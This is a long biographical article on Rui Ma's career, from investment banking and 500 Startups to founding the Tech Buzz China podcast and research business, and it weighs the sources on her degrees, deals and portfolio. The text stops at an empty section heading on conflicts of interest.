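# Rui Ma's career from finance and venture capital to Tech Buzz China

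## Education and early career in finance, to 2012

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst who explains Chinese technology companies to investors and entrepreneurs outside China, mainly through Tech Buzz China, the podcast and research business she started in 2018. The China Project's *Q&A* (2022), an interview about Beijing's crackdown on the technology industry, called her a "veteran analyst". Part of her appeal is that she evaluated companies for banks and funds before she wrote about them. In Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*, she described the podcast as "basically a variation of the same type of work" she would do to understand a company as an investor.

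### Education

Born in China, Ma grew up mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Her biographies all present this bachelor's degree as completed. NFX's *Rui Ma*, a profile in a database of startup investors, also lists business administration as part of the degree.

In March 2014, Ma was still working towards a master's in education at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and an executive MBA (a business degree for people who work while they study) from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the business school INSEAD, according to a speaker's biography in *Rui Ma 马睿* on NihaoHello, a blog for learners of Mandarin. By May 2022, her biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, listed "additional degrees" from Tsinghua, INSEAD, Illinois and Harvard. The NFX profile lists a Master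 of Education in global studies in education from Illinois, with a grade average of 3.95 out of 4, and an executive MBA that included a study of China's early-stage technology investing. She seems to have completed both after 2014, though the only evidence is her own biographies and a database profile, without university records to confirm them.

It is doubtful that Ma completed a master's degree at Harvard. Her NFX profile lists a master's in extension studies, in psychology, on one line and "coursework in preparation for" that degree on another. The second, more specific line is probably accurate, in which case ChinaFile's wording overstates what she had finished. NFX also lists a professional certificate from Stanford in management science and engineering, which is not a degree.

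### From consulting to investing in Greater China

The dates of Ma's first jobs come from the NFX profile, parts of which are plainly garbled. It lists her as a venture partner at a college in Tel Aviv, marks jobs she left long ago as current, and repeats her time at Merrill Lynch under the name Bank of America Merrill Lynch, which did not exist until 2009. These errors are in the undated entries, but the dated entries up to 2010 form a sensible sequence, and most of the employers also appear in other sources. *Rui Ma leaves 500 Startups to launch US-focused fund-of-funds*, a December 2016 report in the trade publication AVCJ, mentions Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, CITIC Securities and the Raine Group.

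The NFX database lists Ma as a systems analyst at Deloitte from 2004 to 2005, but no other biography mentions the job. Systems analysts usually work out what a client's computer systems should do and how to build or repair them.

In 2005 she joined Merrill Lynch as an investment banking analyst, a junior position, in industry coverage and corporate finance. Coverage bankers follow the companies in one industry and seek business from them. Corporate finance largely involves raising money for companies by selling their shares or bonds. After less than a year, Ma moved to mergers and acquisitions at Morgan Stanley, where she worked until 2007.

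Bankers in mergers and acquisitions advise companies that want to buy another company or sell themselves. They estimate what the business is worth, approach possible buyers or sellers, and help negotiate the terms. Junior staff do much of the valuation by projecting a company's earnings, comparing it with similar companies, and testing how the estimate changes if sales fall short. The bank earns a fee, most of which is usually due only if the deal closes.

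In 2007, Ma moved within Morgan Stanley to an investing role, as an associate in real estate principal investing for Greater China (mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan). In principal investing, a firm invests its own money, or money from funds it manages, and owns what it buys. An investor who is too optimistic about a company may lose money years later, whereas an adviser would still collect the fee. Investors therefore spend much of their effort on due diligence, which means checking a company's claims before they pay.

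Ma gave an example of such checking in The One Percent Project's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview recorded in June 2020. More than ten years earlier, she and her colleagues had considered investing in Chinese companies that streamed video peer to peer, with viewers' computers passing the video to one another. They hired a technical consultant to examine the systems. The consultant reported that the technology had not originated in China, but that these companies were among the very few in the world that could serve more than ten million simultaneous viewers at that quality. Ma did not name the employer she had worked for then. She used the case to argue that running a service at Chinese scale takes real technology.

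The move to Greater China investing is consistent with her statement in the same interview that she worked in China from 2007 to 2015. The China Project reports that she spent eight years in Shanghai and Beijing across real estate, media and technology. She recalled that technology was "just not that big of a sector" when she arrived, and that people who wanted to start a company talked about import and export.

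According to the NFX profile, Ma's real estate job ended in 2008, and the next one, at CITIC Securities International Partners, lasted from 2009 to 2010. The profile gives only years, so the gap between the jobs may have lasted days or many months. At CITIC, Ma worked on cross-border mergers and acquisitions, in which the buyer and seller are in different countries and the adviser has to deal with two sets of rules. Chinese law added a good deal to the work. *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, a version of the social network Renren's 2011 prospectus, summarises rules under which a foreign buyer taking control of a Chinese company could have to notify the Ministry of Commerce in advance. A Chinese company investing abroad needed government approval and then had to register with the foreign-exchange authority.

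Ma's job at CITIC is also reported outside the database. Jing Daily's *500 Startups Heads To China* quotes a 2013 TechCrunch report that Ma had advised on cross-border deals at CITIC and had done "investing and advisory services" at the Raine Group.

### The Raine Group and the Renren listing

Raine is a merchant bank, a firm that both advises on deals and invests. Joseph Ravitch, formerly of Goldman Sachs, and Jeffrey Sine, formerly of UBS, founded it in 2009 to work in entertainment, digital media and sport. *US boutique bank unites with Chinese fund*, a press article on The Raine Group's website, puts Raine's own fund at about $500 million. Yuen (2013) reported in *China Media Capital forms partnership with The Raine Group* that Raine had a Beijing office by January 2013.

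NFX lists Ma as an associate in media investing and advisory at Raine but gives no dates. Her job at CITIC ended in 2010, and on 6 February 2013 The Next Web's *500 Startups to set up shop in Beijing* (2013) described her as a former Raine associate, so she worked at Raine sometime between 2010 and early 2013. Her time there included the spring of 2011, when Renren went public in New York.

Renren was a social network on which people used their real names, and the press called it China's Facebook. It had net revenue of $76.5 million in 2010 and about 31 million users who logged in during March 2011, according to International Business Times' *Renren's big day, a prelude to Facebook IPO*. The Next Web wrote that Ma had been "involved in the IPO", the initial public offering in which a company first sells its shares on an exchange. The claim in the notes to a later episode of her own podcast,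 in Pandaily's *Tech Buzz China*, is more modest: her firm at the time "played a small role". (Pandaily is the Chinese technology news site under whose name the podcast began.)

According to the prospectus, Raine Securities, the group's brokerage arm, was Renren's financial adviser and gave "advice and assistance with respect to certain matters" in the offering. It was not an underwriter. Underwriters buy the shares from the company at a discount and resell them to investors, so they carry the risk that the shares will not sell. Renren's underwriters were seven banks, led by Morgan Stanley, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse. Merrill Lynch, by then part of Bank of America, was another of the seven, so two of Ma's former employers had larger roles in the listing than the firm she was working for.

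Raine was to receive about $250,000 if the offering succeeded, far less than the underwriters. In a side transaction, Credit Suisse was to earn 3%, or $900,000, for placing $30 million of shares with an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. The underwriters' main fee was their discount. The estimates of proceeds in Renren's *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2011) imply a discount of about 6%. If the selling shareholders paid the same rate, the discount on the final size of the offering was some $51 million, roughly two hundred times Raine's fee.

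"Small role" is therefore the better description, and it refers to the firm's role. TechCrunch also attributed the advisory role to Raine. Only The Next Web reported that Ma was personally involved, and it did not say what she did. As an associate on a small team, she may well have worked on the assignment, but nothing on record shows which tasks were hers.

The podcast notes put the sum Renren raised at $800 million, but press reports give other figures. Renren first planned to charge $9 to $11 for each American depositary share, a certificate that trades in New York and in this case stood for three ordinary shares. On 29 April it raised the range to $12 to $14. On 4 May, Renren (2011) announced a price of $14 for 53.1 million certificates, or $743.4 million, the total also given in FinanceAsia's *Renren's social network impresses US investors*. The underwriters had an option to buy 15%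 more, and a day later Renren (2011) announced that they had used all of it, which brought the offering to 61,065,000 certificates and $854.9 million. Scoop's *Asia Investment Banking Scorecard* (2011) gives the same total and ranks the sale as the biggest Chinese listing in the United States since Shanda Games raised $1.04 billion in September 2009. Paul, Weiss, the law firm for the selling shareholders, rounds the total to $855 million.

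The correct figure for the public offering is therefore $854.9 million, though Renren did not receive all of it. Existing shareholders sold about $143 million of the shares, which left about $712 million for the company before costs. Affiliates of Alibaba, China Media Capital and CITIC Securities had separately agreed to buy $110 million of new shares at the offering price, which brought Renren's total to about $822 million. The podcast's $800 million could be a loose rounding of that total or of the full offering.

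The listing also shows how advising differs from investing. Renren's shares rose 28.6% on their first day, despite an accounting scandal and a resignation from the company's audit committee. They peaked at $24 and then fell steadily, according to Powell's *China's Facebook basks in the glow* (2012). Raine's fee depended only on the completion of the sale, but the three private buyers had promised to hold their shares for 180 days and were exposed to any change in the price during that time. Raine took that kind of risk the same spring when it bought into the parent company of *Vice* magazine with its own money, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Raine Group in Investment in Vice Holding Inc* (2011). Ma's job title covered both advising and investing, but no source links her to the Vice investment. She discussed Renren's decline in a podcast episode in November 2018.

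### How long the finance career lasted

Ma's biographies differ on how long she worked in finance. NihaoHello's 2014 text and General Assembly's *Rui Ma*, a teaching profile from around the same time, both give "nearly a decade" in private equity (buying stakes in companies that are not on a stock exchange) and mergers and acquisitions at Raine, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Her own profile on Clarity, an advice site, describes a "decade-long finance career". ChinaFile and The Wire China's *Rui Ma* give "a decade", and *Rui Ma* from Speakers Connect, a speakers' agency, gives "more than a decade".

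The dated jobs support only the earliest wording, and only on a generous reading. She could have joined Merrill Lynch no earlier than the start of 2005, about eight years before her appointment at 500 Startups in February 2013. Including Deloitte makes it nine years at most, but her work there was consulting on computer systems, not private equity or mergers and acquisitions. The three firms named in the biographies account for at most about seven years, because that count excludes the CITIC job and any gap around it. "More than a decade" is accurate only if it includes her later years as a startup investor.

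Totals that cover more of her career fit the dates better. In 2020 she spoke of about 15 years in investment banking, private equity and venture capital, which matches a start in 2005. ChinaFile's 2022 figure of "nearly two decades" in technology and finance matches a start at Deloitte in 2004.

### The terms of startup investing

Renren had tens of millions of users when Raine advised it, while Ma's next employer invested in companies that might have only a few staff and an early product. Investors classify such investments by the age of the company and the source of the money. An angel investor puts personal money into very young companies. Seed investment is the first outside money a startup takes, usually a small sum for a small share, and it may come from angels or a specialised fund. Venture capital is the wider business of investing in young companies through funds, whose managers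 raise money from outside investors, spread it over many startups and take part of any profit. "Pre-IPO" investors invest last, shortly before a company sells shares to the public.

In 2013 Ma joined 500 Startups as its first venture partner for China. It was a seed fund that also ran an accelerator, a programme that gives startups training, contacts and a little money in return for shares. Most startups fail, and stakes in them are hard to sell before an acquisition or stock market listing, so seed investors make many small investments and count on a few large successes to cover the losses. The valuation methods Ma had used at Morgan Stanley are of limited help at this stage because a new company has few or no earnings to project. Investors have to judge the founders and the likely size of the market instead.

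## Investing for 500 Startups and as an angel, from 2013

500 Startups made far more investments than a typical venture capital firm. By February 2017, seven years after it started in Silicon Valley, it had about 1,700 companies in its portfolio, according to Tech in Asia's *What 500 Startups’ new China boss has on her wishlist* (2017). Three were worth more than $1 billion and 40 were worth just over $100 million, together about one in forty of the companies. In May 2017, co-founder Dave McClure told Tech in Asia that probably no more than a tenth of the companies in its accelerator grew large, and that the bigger successes took five to ten years to appear.

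If a fund puts $100,000 into each of 100 startups and 90 of them fail, the other ten must return an average of $1 million each, ten times what the fund paid, for it to recover its $10 million. Some of those ten will return much less, so one or two have to grow enormously. 500 Startups spread its investments over some 60 countries.

### The job in Beijing

McClure announced the move into China in February 2013 at the firm's Demo Day, where startups pitch to investors. Ma became a venture partner, a title firms often give to someone who finds and recommends deals but does not run the fund. According to Jing Daily, her job was to invest and look for deals from Beijing.

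She described the job more fully that May in The Next Web's *500 Startups’ Rui Ma on getting into China early* (2013). As the firm's only venture partner in China, she looked for startups there for its global fund. She also helped portfolio companies work out whether they could expand into China, since several had noticed their products catching on there. She spent about half her time in Beijing and divided the rest between Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Silicon Valley. She expected to eventually build a team to run either an accelerator, as the firm did in Mexico, or a regional seed fund, but had not yet decided which.

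She argued for entering a market before larger venture capital firms crowd in. Once they do, they bid up the value of young companies, so a seed investor gets a smaller share for the same money.

### What she looked for

500 Startups typically invested between $25,000 and $200,000 in a company. Ma wanted startups that could show revenue or profit very early, from transactions they could repeat and scale up with little capital. She said companies should "prove their concept, or fail quickly", an idea from the lean startup method, which advises founders to test a cheap early version of their product on real customers before spending heavily.

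In practice this favoured what she called "the boring startups", companies that sell services to small and medium-sized businesses. She also liked marketplaces, sites such as Alibaba's Taobao that bring buyers and sellers together. Most of her experience was with marketplaces, according to The Next Web. Three months earlier, however, The Next Web had quoted her LinkedIn profile, which listed her investment focus as film, music, animation, online games, online video and e-commerce. Apart from e-commerce, those are mostly the consumer entertainment businesses that she now ranked lower.

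The preference suited a fund that wrote small cheques. Consumer apps often have to spend heavily to attract users before they earn anything, and in China they also had to compete with many imitators. McClure said in 2017 that an interesting idea would attract 20 competitors within a year elsewhere, but perhaps 100 or 200 in China. He recalled the collapse of the group-buying sites, which sold discounts to customers who bought together, and said he did not want to compete on cash. A $200,000 investment could do little to help a company win a price war, but a company with paying business customers might avoid one altogether.

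Ma gave The Next Web two examples, both investments that 500 Startups had made before she joined. ChinaNetCloud, which managed servers and cloud computing for other companies, was the firm's first investment in China, in 2010. 500 Startups liked its team and the fact that customers would pay for the service. Affinity China helped wealthy Chinese people travel and shop abroad, and 500 Startups and RRE Ventures funded its seed round in 2011. Ma conceded that it was not exactly a business service but argued that it was "very defensible", because arranging a trip to the Hamptons or a weekend at a prestigious golf course takes experienced staff in several countries, whom a copycat cannot hire overnight.

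The two cases explain the firm's criteria but are not evidence of Ma's own judgement. The criteria also changed, and by March 2014 the top of the range had risen to $250,000, according to Startup Grind's *Rui Ma (500 Startups)* (2014), the notice for a talk she gave in Shanghai. Her priorities that year were cross-border companies, early education, productivity tools for small businesses, mobile advertising, and products that combine hardware with software.

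### The companies in her portfolio

The best evidence of Ma's own investments is an interview from around 2015, Analyse Asia's *The 500 Startups footprint in Greater China & Angel Investing*. The interview notes list five companies from her portfolio: Pantry, Roam & Wander, Shopline, Fiberead and MicroBenefits. The notes do not give the size or date of any investment.

Shopline is the easiest of the five to follow. Raymond Yip, Tony Wong and Fiona Lau founded it in Hong Kong in late 2013 to let shopkeepers with little technical skill set up online stores with built-in local payment and delivery options. It went through 500 Startups' accelerator in the United States in 2014, in its tenth group of companies, according to The Paypers' *Shopline raises USD 1.2 mln for upgraded social media commerce in Asia* (2015).

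In February 2015 Shopline raised $1.2 million in a seed round from 500 Startups, Ardent Capital, SXE Ventures, East Ventures and COENT Venture Partners. HuffPost reported that 500 Startups and Ardent led the round. Yip told Inside Retail Asia that the company had only just begun to hire, growing from three people to nine, and that the founders had worked without pay for a time.

Shopline fitted Ma's criteria closely, since it sold a dull but useful service to small businesses and charged for it from the start. It charged $40 a month with no fee on each sale, according to PerformanceIN (2015). FinSMEs' *Shopline Closes $1.2M Seed Funding Round* (2015) reports more than 15,000 merchant shops, which at $40 a month would have brought in over $7 million a year. A company with that income is unlikely to have left its founders unpaid, so most of the shops were probably on free trials, paying less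 or inactive.

SHOPLINE grew slowly for several years. In June 2019 it announced it was expanding into Malaysia after raising $2 million, a modest sum for a company more than five years old, in a round led by CDIB Capital Group and Alibaba's fund for Hong Kong entrepreneurs (SHOPLINE, 2019).

JOYY, a Singapore-based livestreaming company listed on Nasdaq, already owned part of Shopline when it took the company over. According to JOYY's 2025 annual report, it consolidated Shopline in August 2022, which means it began including all of Shopline's results in its own accounts. Accounting rules require a company that gains control of a business it already part-owns to revalue the old stake and record any increase as profit. JOYY reported net income from continuing operations of $515.3 million for the third quarter of 2022, up from $7.5 million a year earlier, and attributed the rise mainly to this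 one-off gain. The gain was on paper, but it implies that JOYY's earlier stake in Shopline had become worth hundreds of millions of dollars more than its book value.

Shopline has kept growing since. JOYY (2026) reported that Shopline's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $37.8 million, up 24.7% from a year earlier and about 6% of the group's total. Shopline has moved away from the flat monthly fee of 2015 and now earns money from payments, marketing and cross-border delivery as well as subscriptions.

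For a seed investor this looks like a success, though how much 500 Startups made from it is unclear. Reports of the seed round give the total raised but not what each investor paid or received. Later rounds would have reduced the firm's percentage stake unless it invested more, and it may have sold its shares well before 2022. It is also hard to say how much credit belongs to Ma. She counted Shopline as part of her portfolio, but reports of the seed round mention only the firm, and colleagues in the United States ran the accelerator.

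### Thirty-five investments and no China fund

By March 2016 Ma was a partner in charge of Greater China, assisted by Norman Chang, an investment associate. Vallis (2016) interviewed them both in *EP23* of the podcast *Tech in Shanghai*. Ma also became the firm's head of global fundraising, finding outside investors for its funds. According to Trusted Insight, she moved to its American operations during 2016, which left the firm without a recognised base in China for some time.

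While she was at 500 Startups, the firm did not launch the regional fund or accelerator she had expected in 2013. By February 2017 it had made 35 investments in Greater China but had no fund for the region, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China*, a report on the choice of her successor. It invested through other funds, including 500 Durians, which covered Southeast Asia, and the Mobile Collective, a $10 million fund for mobile technology. It was more willing to commit elsewhere in Asia. TechCrunch's *500 Startups Is Raising A $10M Fund In Thailand* described 500 TukTuks, a $10 million fund solely for Thailand, where few venture firms operated.

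The total of 35 covers the whole firm rather than Ma alone. It presumably includes ChinaNetCloud and Affinity China, two investments that predate her. Edith Yeung, who succeeded Ma, had been running the Mobile Collective from San Francisco. Ten of the firm's investments were in Hong Kong. The best known, the humour site 9gag, is not among the five companies Ma discussed as hers.

Competition partly explains why 500 Startups was slow to start a China fund. Tech Wire Asia noted that Chinese venture firms had large enough funds to finance a startup alone, while 500 Startups typically invested about $200,000 and usually needed partners. Startups with a huge home market also had less reason to want a foreign investor. McClure said that high prices and fierce competition had made the firm cautious about China. Yeung planned to spend 60% to 70% of her time helping companies already in the portfolio,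 especially foreign ones that might do well in China.

### The planned fund of funds

Tech Wire Asia, citing LinkedIn, says Ma left 500 Startups in November 2016, while AVCJ says December. The news came out on 5 December, when her LinkedIn profile listed a "New Unnamed Project — fund-of-funds" (Pandey, 2016, *500 Startups Rui Ma to set up FoF*). She may have left in November and announced it later.

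A fund of funds invests in other investment funds, not directly in companies. AVCJ, citing a statement on Ma's WeChat account, reported that Ma's would be based in San Francisco and back managers who made angel and seed investments in Silicon Valley. Most of the money was to come from Chinese investors. She would also help the American startups find Chinese partners if they wanted to expand to China, much as she had done at 500 Startups.

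Such a fund collects money from its investors and divides it among perhaps ten seed funds, each of which buys stakes in dozens of startups. The investor gets a small interest in several hundred companies, which improves the odds of owning a successful one. In 500 Startups' portfolio, about one company in forty had become valuable. If every startup had that same independent chance, someone who backed ten would have about a 22% chance of owning at least one such success, and someone who backed 100 would have about a 92% chance. A wealthy investor in China would also have struggled to judge Silicon Valley's seed managers from a distance, or to persuade the better ones to take the money, and Ma could offer to do both.

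The drawback is a second layer of fees. Seed funds commonly keep around 20% of any profit, so $100 of profit leaves $80. If the fund of funds then takes 5% of that, the investor receives $76, before subtracting the yearly management fees that both funds charge. The investor also has to keep paying in, because investors in a venture fund usually pay the sum they promised in instalments, as the manager finds investments.

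This made the plan very sensitive to China's capital controls, which limit how much money people and companies may move out of the country. The government tightened them sharply in late 2016, just as Ma was starting. MacroPolo's *The Rise, Fall, and Future of Chinese Money in Silicon Valley* (2017) described the preceding period as a frenzy. The research firm CB Insights recorded 210 deals involving Chinese investors in 2015, five times as many as in 2012. The funding rounds they joined totaled $9.9 billion, nine times the 2012 figure.

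Those totals are only a rough guide. They include money from non-Chinese investors in the same rounds, which exaggerates the Chinese share, but they leave out the many unreported deals. The average is about $47 million a deal, so large later-stage rounds must account for most of the value. The seed money Ma was interested in would have been a small part of the total.

The new rules almost stopped the flow of money, and they were still in effect seven months later. An employee at the Silicon Valley venture arm of the state-owned carmaker Shanghai Auto told MacroPolo that even his office could not get funds from its parent company. Investors who already held dollars outside China could keep investing, including the technology groups Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and experienced venture firms such as Sinovation Ventures and ZhenFund. Rich individuals who were new to venture investing suffered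 most.

In the article, Ma described this type of investor as a man who had built a company in a traditional industry, taken it public and now wanted to try Silicon Valley, with no experience of technology or venture funds. "In 2016, really everyone I knew had a fund," she said. She knew four graduate students at Stanford who had shown groups of rich visitors around and come away with money to invest in other students. She thought an investor who had capital and kept placing bets would eventually succeed, "unless you're consistently stupid or consistently unlucky". 500 Startups reasoned the same way, but this approach depended on capital, which the controls removed.

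The inexperienced investors she described were probably the natural customers for her fund, because they had good reason to pay someone to choose their investments. The big technology groups and established venture firms could choose their own. If so, her plan was especially vulnerable to the controls.

There is no record that the fund ever finished raising its money. Reports from the time describe her plans but don't name an investor or a target size. AVCJ wrote in February 2017 that she had "set up" the fund, but it gave no details beyond the original plan. The fund is also missing from her 2022 ChinaFile biography and from her NFX profile, which lists dozens of positions, many of them minor. It most likely never began operating. The timing makes the capital controls the obvious explanation, but Ma does not mention her fund in the MacroPolo article.

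### Angel investing and other roles

Ma also invested her own money. NFX lists her as an independent angel investor, and an undated biography for the podcast *Diversity & Mentorship In Tech* describes her as an angel investor and an adviser to several startups and funds. Neither names a company she backed or gives a sum or date, so her angel investing is much less well documented than her work at 500 Startups. According to ChinaFile, she also ran the TBC Syndicate, an investment group connected with her later business.

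Her other positions from these years are known only from the same kind of source. The longest was at Rookie Fund, where NFX lists her as executive chairman from 2015 to 2023, so she started while still at 500 Startups. The podcast biography describes it as a nonprofit network of student venture funds in Asia. Students at such funds generally look for startups and decide on small investments with guidance from experienced investors, which would fit her interest in education. There is no record of which companies the network backed or whether Ma had a say in choosing them.

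From 2017 to 2019 she was a mentor and venture partner at Zeroth.ai, an accelerator for AI startups. A mentor may give a few hours of advice, while a venture partner normally helps find investments. No investment there is credited to her. She also advised UNICEF on innovation. NFX lists her role at UNICEF's innovations lab, while the podcast biography lists it at UNICEF's Innovation Fund. Neither gives dates.

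In 2018 Ma founded Euzen Labs, a "venture lab" for technology meant to improve wellbeing. A venture lab usually develops new businesses itself, but there is no record of Euzen Labs launching a product or company. NFX still describes her first as the founder of Euzen Labs, although she became far better known for Tech Buzz China, which she started the same year.

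## The Tech Buzz China podcast, newsletter and research business

In 2017 Ma told the founder of Pandaily, whom she had known for years, how popular podcasts had become in the United States and suggested that he start one. She told Telum Media that he liked the idea but could not find a host, and many months later he asked her to try it. The first episode came out on 17 April 2018, with Ying-Ying Lu as co-host.

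The episode lasted twelve minutes and covered three companies, according to Pandaily's episode notes. The news app Toutiao's sister app for jokes had just been permanently banned, and Ma compared the public apology by Toutiao's chief executive with Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before the US Congress that month. Lu discussed the ride-hailing company Didi's move into food delivery and the sale of the bike-sharing company Mobike to Meituan, which runs a food delivery and local services app.

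In Pandaily's *Ep. 51* (2019), a replay of a call with subscribers to the China news company SupChina, Ma described a gap that the show could fill. She said that a lot of good Chinese writing about the country's technology companies had appeared in the previous five years but little of it reached English readers, while the best English articles appeared in Chinese almost the next day.

### Ying-Ying Lu and the founding

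Ma met Lu while both were living in Beijing. Pandaily's notes describe Lu as an entrepreneur who worked in Chinese technology for many years, but they don't name any of her companies or employers.

Lu and Ma had equal parts in the early episodes, each usually presenting her own story. In the third, Ma covered the American ban on selling components to the telecoms company ZTE, while Lu covered the reaction to a Human Rights Watch report on sexist hiring in Chinese technology companies. From the fifth episode on, they usually discussed a single subject together. In July 2018 they took opposite sides on Xiaomi, which had just listed in Hong Kong. One argued that it was an internet company with plenty of room to grow, and the other that it was a phone maker held back by its promise to earn no more than 5% on hardware.

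Ma's biographies credit her alone with founding Tech Buzz China. ChinaFile and the venture capital firm a16z write that she founded it in 2018, and The Wire China says she "started" it. In the 2019 call, however, Ma said she had started it "along with" Lu.

The accounts agree if the podcast and the later company are treated as separate. The podcast belonged to Pandaily. The hosts introduced it as "a part of Pandaily.com" in Pandaily's *Ep. 50* (2019), and Pandaily's own listing of the show includes a Pandaily copyright claim. Ma had the idea, and she and Lu launched the podcast together, so Lu can fairly be called its co-founder. No source gives Lu that title or a share in the research business that Ma built under the same name, so the title does not fit there.

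### How the hosts made an episode

Ma scanned the headlines several times a day to see what people in Chinese technology were discussing. She then chose the subjects she thought mattered most outside China, preferring those useful to foreign investors and entrepreneurs. She occasionally picked a story because she thought others had misreported it.

The hosts worked from a full script. They met to record at first, but during the pandemic each recorded her part alone, which the script made easy. Ma said it might even save time, since they could practise their lines beforehand.

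Many episodes also included recorded comments from outsiders. Karl Ulrich, a vice dean at the Wharton business school, spoke about bike sharing, and the fund manager Lee Gao discussed the fall in Tencent's share price. Ma told Telum Media that she preferred consultants and advisers who spoke excellent English. The hosts had already done the research, so they wanted a clear point of view more than further detail. They never invited company representatives, because they worried about objectivity.

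Ma does not consider herself a typical journalist. She did not try to break news, and most of her sources spoke off the record. Such sources can improve an analyst's judgement, but listeners cannot check what they said. Ma called the show independent analysis in the form of an explainer, and said the format also let her discuss a company's cultural and social effects, which an investor's report might leave out.

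As of July 2019, the show's most popular episode was its fortieth, from that March, about the Shanghai stock exchange's new board for technology companies. The hosts thought the board could open within months, if not weeks, much sooner than sceptics assumed. It opened on 22 July with 25 companies.

Ma's view of Luckin Coffee, a fast-growing chain that sold mostly through pick-up kiosks, has held up less well. In the July 2019 call, she responded to a writer who had called the company a Ponzi scheme. She said Luckin had lost two dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2018 but was now losing only about one. She thought coffee was profitable enough that the model might work, but said it was too early to tell. In April 2020, Luckin disclosed that employees had fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan of sales, starting in the second quarter of 2019. Ma's cautious assessment had relied on the company's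 reported results, an approach that fails when those results are false.

The episode notes contain smaller mistakes. The notes on Google's history in China give both 2010 and 2014 as the year it left. The title of the episode on Alibaba's 2018 Singles' Day sale includes the figure $30.8 billion, but its notes put Alibaba's sales that day at $25 billion. The notes may not have been checked in the same way as the scripts, but they are a poor source for exact figures.

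### Two examples: Pinduoduo and Renren

The seventeenth episode, released in August 2018, was about Pinduoduo, a shopping app that had just listed on Nasdaq three years after its founding. Pinduoduo charged shoppers less if they bought as a group, which gave them a reason to recruit their friends. The hosts used the company's prospectus to examine what its founder, Colin Huang, intended, and whether the app was a combination of "Costco and Disneyland".

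Pinduoduo began as a side project, according to the notes for *Ep. 17* from The China Project, the podcast's distributor. A sister company, Pinhaohuo, sold fruit and other perishable goods directly, and the Pinduoduo marketplace was meant to test which products suited group buying. By 2017 the marketplace was bringing in 99.8% of revenue. Over the latest twelve months, 344 million buyers placed 7.5 billion orders worth $41.8 billion. JD.com, an older rival, had 302 million buyers, and Alibaba had 552 million.

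Those totals work out to less than $6 an order, and the average buyer placed about 22 orders and spent about $120 over the year. Pinduoduo had overtaken JD.com in number of customers by selling them very cheap things often. The $41.8 billion was the value of the goods sold, and most of that money went to the merchants, so Pinduoduo's own revenue was much smaller.

The notes leave two questions open for investors: whether lawsuits over counterfeit goods would hurt the company, and whether customers who had come for a group discount would stay. They also include doubts about whether it was fair to compare a "3-year-old child" with much older companies.

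The hosts had already presented the cases for and against investing in Pinduoduo in their second episode that April. Mark Pols, a former investor at GGV Capital, said the company had tapped into "an enduring human need". Ma also relayed comments from Kathy Xu, an early investor in JD.com, on why Xu had decided not to invest. The August episode ended by returning to Pols, the more optimistic of the two.

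The thirtieth episode, in November 2018, was a post-mortem on Renren, whose 2011 listing Ma's firm had advised on. The company had agreed to sell its social network for $20 million in cash and $40 million in stock, about 7% of what investors had paid in the public offering. The comparison is loose, because the offering covered only some of the shares and the company kept its other businesses.

By then those businesses mattered far more than the social network. According to the notes for The China Project's *Ep. 30*, Renren's revenue in 2016 was $63 million, half its earlier level and less than it had earned in the year before it listed. In 2017, three quarters of revenue came from selling and financing used cars. The social network contributed 9% of revenue in the second quarter of 2018. Twelve hours after the chief executive, Joe Chen, announced the sale in a post on the network, only about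 800 people had viewed the post.

The hosts considered bad strategy, Chen's ethics and lack of vision, and the company's habit of chasing each new trend. They called Renren the greatest "train wreck" of the Chinese internet, a firmer verdict than they had reached on Pinduoduo, but also an easier one because Renren had already failed. Chen had bought the original network, Xiaonei, from Wang Xing, who later founded Meituan. The podcast ran an admiring episode about Meituan that June.

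### From podcast to business

Episodes soon became longer. The one on Pinduoduo ran 36 minutes, three times the length of the first. According to the release dates listed by Tech Buzz China, the show came out weekly in 2018, apart from a few breaks, but every two weeks by April 2019. Longer scripts probably contributed to the change, though neither host gave a reason.

SupChina, later renamed The China Project, distributed the show through its Sinica Podcast Network. It also sold a membership that included calls with experts, and Ma's July 2019 call was one of the first. In August, she made another live recording, an interview with the author Matt Sheehan at the Asia Society in San Francisco.

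Most listeners were in the United States and Southeast Asia. The general audience may not have been large, since the hosts were still asking listeners that summer to help them reach 100 ratings on iTunes. But a small audience can support a business if some listeners are professional investors who will pay for more than a podcast.

Tech Buzz China ran its first investor trip in Beijing and Shanghai from 7 to 13 October 2019. It sold places by invitation only, to people who invest in listed companies. Pandaily ran a separate week-long tour from 13 October for anyone curious about Chinese technology, and the podcast's hosts told listeners not to confuse the two.

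The investors spent the week in back-to-back company meetings. The China Project lists ten of the companies they met. The podcast had already covered six of these, including Xiaomi, the shopping and lifestyle app Xiaohongshu and the investment bank China Renaissance. Participants rated the meeting with the video site Bilibili, one of the other four, as one of the best, and the podcast released an episode about the company in December.

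The notes to that episode also advertised a second trip, for 2 to 6 March 2020, open to full-time investors with at least ten years' experience. On 7 February, when most of China was in lockdown, the podcast released a special episode on the coronavirus. The trip almost certainly did not go ahead as planned.

The original podcast stopped after 84 numbered episodes, most likely in 2021. Counting from episode 60, the coronavirus special, at one episode every two weeks, the 84th would have come out in early January 2021, or somewhat later with breaks. Pandaily lists that episode's subject as the *2021 China Internet Report*, which is consistent with a 2021 release. Pandaily's separate listing on Apple Podcasts gives the active years as 2019 to 2022, but the show began in 2018, so those years are a poor guide to the original release dates.

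Lu was still co-host in late 2020, when Ma spoke to Telum Media, and the original feed still listed her when episode 84 appeared. Neither host seems to have announced Lu's departure. Ma's 2022 biography at ChinaFile does not mention Lu, so her role probably ended with the Pandaily show or soon afterwards.

By May 2022 Ma was also consulting for investors, funds and entrepreneurs on Chinese companies' products and strategies. She had told Telum Media that she was especially interested in how those companies organised themselves, because their ways of managing people might work elsewhere even if the products that succeed in China do not.

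Tech Buzz China now publishes written research for subscribers in a newsletter, Tech Buzz China Insider. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) introduces the company's guide to China's AI labs. The first half of the post is free, and the deeper analysis is for paying subscribers. The byline gives only the company's name and the text uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell how much of it Ma wrote or who edited it.

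### Conflicts of interest

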